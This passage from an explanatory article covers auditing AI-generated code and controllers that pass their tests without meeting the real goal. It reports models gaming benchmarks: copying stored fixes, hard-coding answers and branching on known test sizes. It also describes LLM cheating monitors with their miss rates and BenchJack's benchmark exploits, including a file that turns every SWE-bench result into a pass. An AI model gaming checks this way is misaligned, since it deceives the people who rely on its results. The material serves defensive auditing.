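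The same goes for a pendulum. The force that pulls it back is proportional to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle in radians. The formula $\theta - \theta^3/6$ is not exactly $\sin\theta$, but its error is below 0.06% up to 0.5 radians, or 29°. A clock's pendulum never swings that far, so the formula is good enough for a clock. At 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upside down, the formula gives −1.5 and the true value is 0.14. A controller that used the formula to swing a pendulum up from rest would push the wrong way.

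Accurate prediction is enough when the conditions of use stay inside the tested range and someone would notice if they didn't. People need more than that if they want to reuse the model for a new quantity or change the equipment. In the Othello experiments, networks that tracked the board more closely also tended to do better when researchers retrained them on new questions about the board.

### The inputs behind the result

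A program can match its target by using information it won't have in use. The auditor should list every file and signal the program could read, then remove or scramble them one at a time. If the score hardly changes without an input that ought to matter, the program wasn't using it, as with the driving planner that did well with blank camera images. If the score drops sharply without an input that exists only in the test, the program won't do as well outside the test.

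*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported that it solved 81.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. For about a quarter of its correct answers, the model had copied the official repair from the project's stored history. A simulator can leak information in a similar way if the controller reads the exact temperature from it, while the real box has only a noisy thermometer. Adding realistic noise and delay to the reading would reveal this.

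### Reading the code and the reasoning

Some faults are obvious in the program's text. A search for lines that compare a setting with a fixed number, such as "if the size is 256", found every program in Gallego's study that used an explicit special route. The models sometimes explained why they had added such a route. GPT-5.5 wrote that it would return early for 256 because "the benchmark sizes are already known".

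Other faults leave no such trace. The multiplication program that fell to 0.34 times its original speed contained no special route, and in ten rounds of reasoning the model never mentioned the mode in which the program was slow. The wrong constant in the lookup program was off by 5 in a number of about 8.6 billion. One task's rule against special cases didn't help either. It forbade hard-coding the test's settings, so the winning program read the setting at run time and branched on its value.

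A language model can read an agent's work and judge whether it cheated. *EvilGenie* gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy by putting the tests in a file the agents could read and edit. Language models then judged the code submitted by two of the agents, and people reviewed the flagged cases. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. But the data contained only 12 cases of gaming or of shortcuts that didn't solve the whole problem, and some others may have gone unnoticed because people didn't read every unflagged program. On METR's longer and more complex tasks, a similar judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs.

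Held-out tests added little in *EvilGenie*. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four of those were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. File-edit alarms could also give false positives, since Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed.

This seems to contradict Gallego, who found many faults using a single held-out run, but the two differ mainly in how they chose their held-out tests. *EvilGenie* set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, so the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. If a shortcut fails on 2% of such tests, ten of them will catch it only 18% of the time. Gallego deliberately chose a condition unlike the measured ones, where a program tuned to the measured conditions tends to fail.

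The faults also differed, since a list of stored answers is easy to recognise in code, but the speed of a GPU program on different data is hard to judge without running it. Gallego's search also selected the fastest program over many rounds, whereas *EvilGenie* gave each agent ten minutes and didn't select among its attempts. Auditing a tuned controller is closer to Gallego's case, so the auditor should put more weight on testing under new conditions, but reading the code takes little effort and catches other faults.

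In nine *EvilGenie* problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded the expected answers on 44% of these problems and 0.7% of the others. Auditors who find hard-coded answers should therefore also check whether an honest solution could have passed.

### Auditing the benchmark itself

A good benchmark score warrants the same suspicion, because the benchmark may be easy to game. Thaman points out that if a test doesn't check for exploits, a successful exploit appears as a higher score.

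Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for such weaknesses before anyone uses the scores. The agent maps which parts of the test rely on data that a model can influence and scans them for eight types of flaw, such as storing the answers where the model can read them or running the model's code alongside the scoring code. It then writes a working exploit.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents. It produced working exploits for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. The SWE-bench exploit needs only a nine-line file, which the testing software loads automatically and which changes every result to a pass.

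These results don't prove that any published score is false, and many of the flaws can be repaired. The researchers alternated attacks and repairs on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, and the share of tasks open to exploits fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of them, three rounds of repairs removed every exploit that BenchJack could find.

### A worked audit of an invented controller

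In this invented example, a motor turns a laboratory stirrer, and the numbers come from solving the equations of a simple motor. The motor gains 100 rpm per volt, and the liquid slows it by 100 rpm, so 11 V gives 1,000 rpm. After a change in voltage, the motor completes 63% of the resulting change in speed in half a second. The physical goal is to hold 1,000 rpm while the liquid thickens and its slowing effect rises from 100 to 200 rpm.

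A language model writes a controller. The checker starts the motor from rest and requires every reading in the last second of a five-second run to lie within ±2% of 1,000 rpm, or between 980 and 1,020. The controller passes with an error below 0.001 rpm. The audit gives these results:

| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: constant 11 V, no controller | 1,000 rpm | also passes |
| New target of 500 rpm | 475 rpm (5% low) | fails |
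| New start at 1,500 rpm | 1,000 rpm | passes |
| Simulator step halved | no visible change | passes |
| Simulated motor 5% weaker | 972 rpm (2.8% low) | fails |
| Peak voltage, not in the score | 21 V, with a limit of 24 V | passes |
| Speed in the thickened liquid, not in the score | 950 rpm (5% low) | fails |
| Speed sensor stuck at 1,000 rpm | 1,000 rpm | still passes |

The constant-voltage baseline shows that passing the test doesn't require a controller, and this controller still passes when its speed sensor is stuck. The controller's only advantage over a constant voltage in the original test is that it enters the band after 0.98 seconds instead of 1.96, and the checker doesn't take that difference into account.

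Reading the code explains the rest. The voltage is

$$V = 0.011\,r + 0.01\,(r - y)$$

where $r$ is the target and $y$ the measured speed. The motor needs 0.01 V for each rpm of the target, plus 1 V to overcome the thin liquid. The model folded that extra volt into the factor 0.011, which is right only when the target is 1,000 rpm. If the liquid slows the motor by $L$ rpm, the speed settles below the target by

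$$\frac{L - 0.1\,r}{2}$$

The error is zero in the original test, 25 rpm at a target of 500, and 50 rpm in the thickened liquid. The controller would be adequate for a stirrer that always runs at 1,000 rpm in the same thin liquid, as long as the motor keeps its strength, but it isn't adequate for the stated goal.

An engineer could replace 0.011 with 0.01 and add a term that keeps raising the voltage while the speed is too low, by 0.02 V per second for each rpm of error. The simulated speed then stays within 1 rpm of the target if the liquid thickens steadily over a minute. But from rest, the motor overshoots to about 1,109 rpm before settling. The original checker would not detect this because it tests only the last second. If 1,109 rpm would splash the liquid, the overshoot needs its own limit, and the new controller has to go through the same checks.
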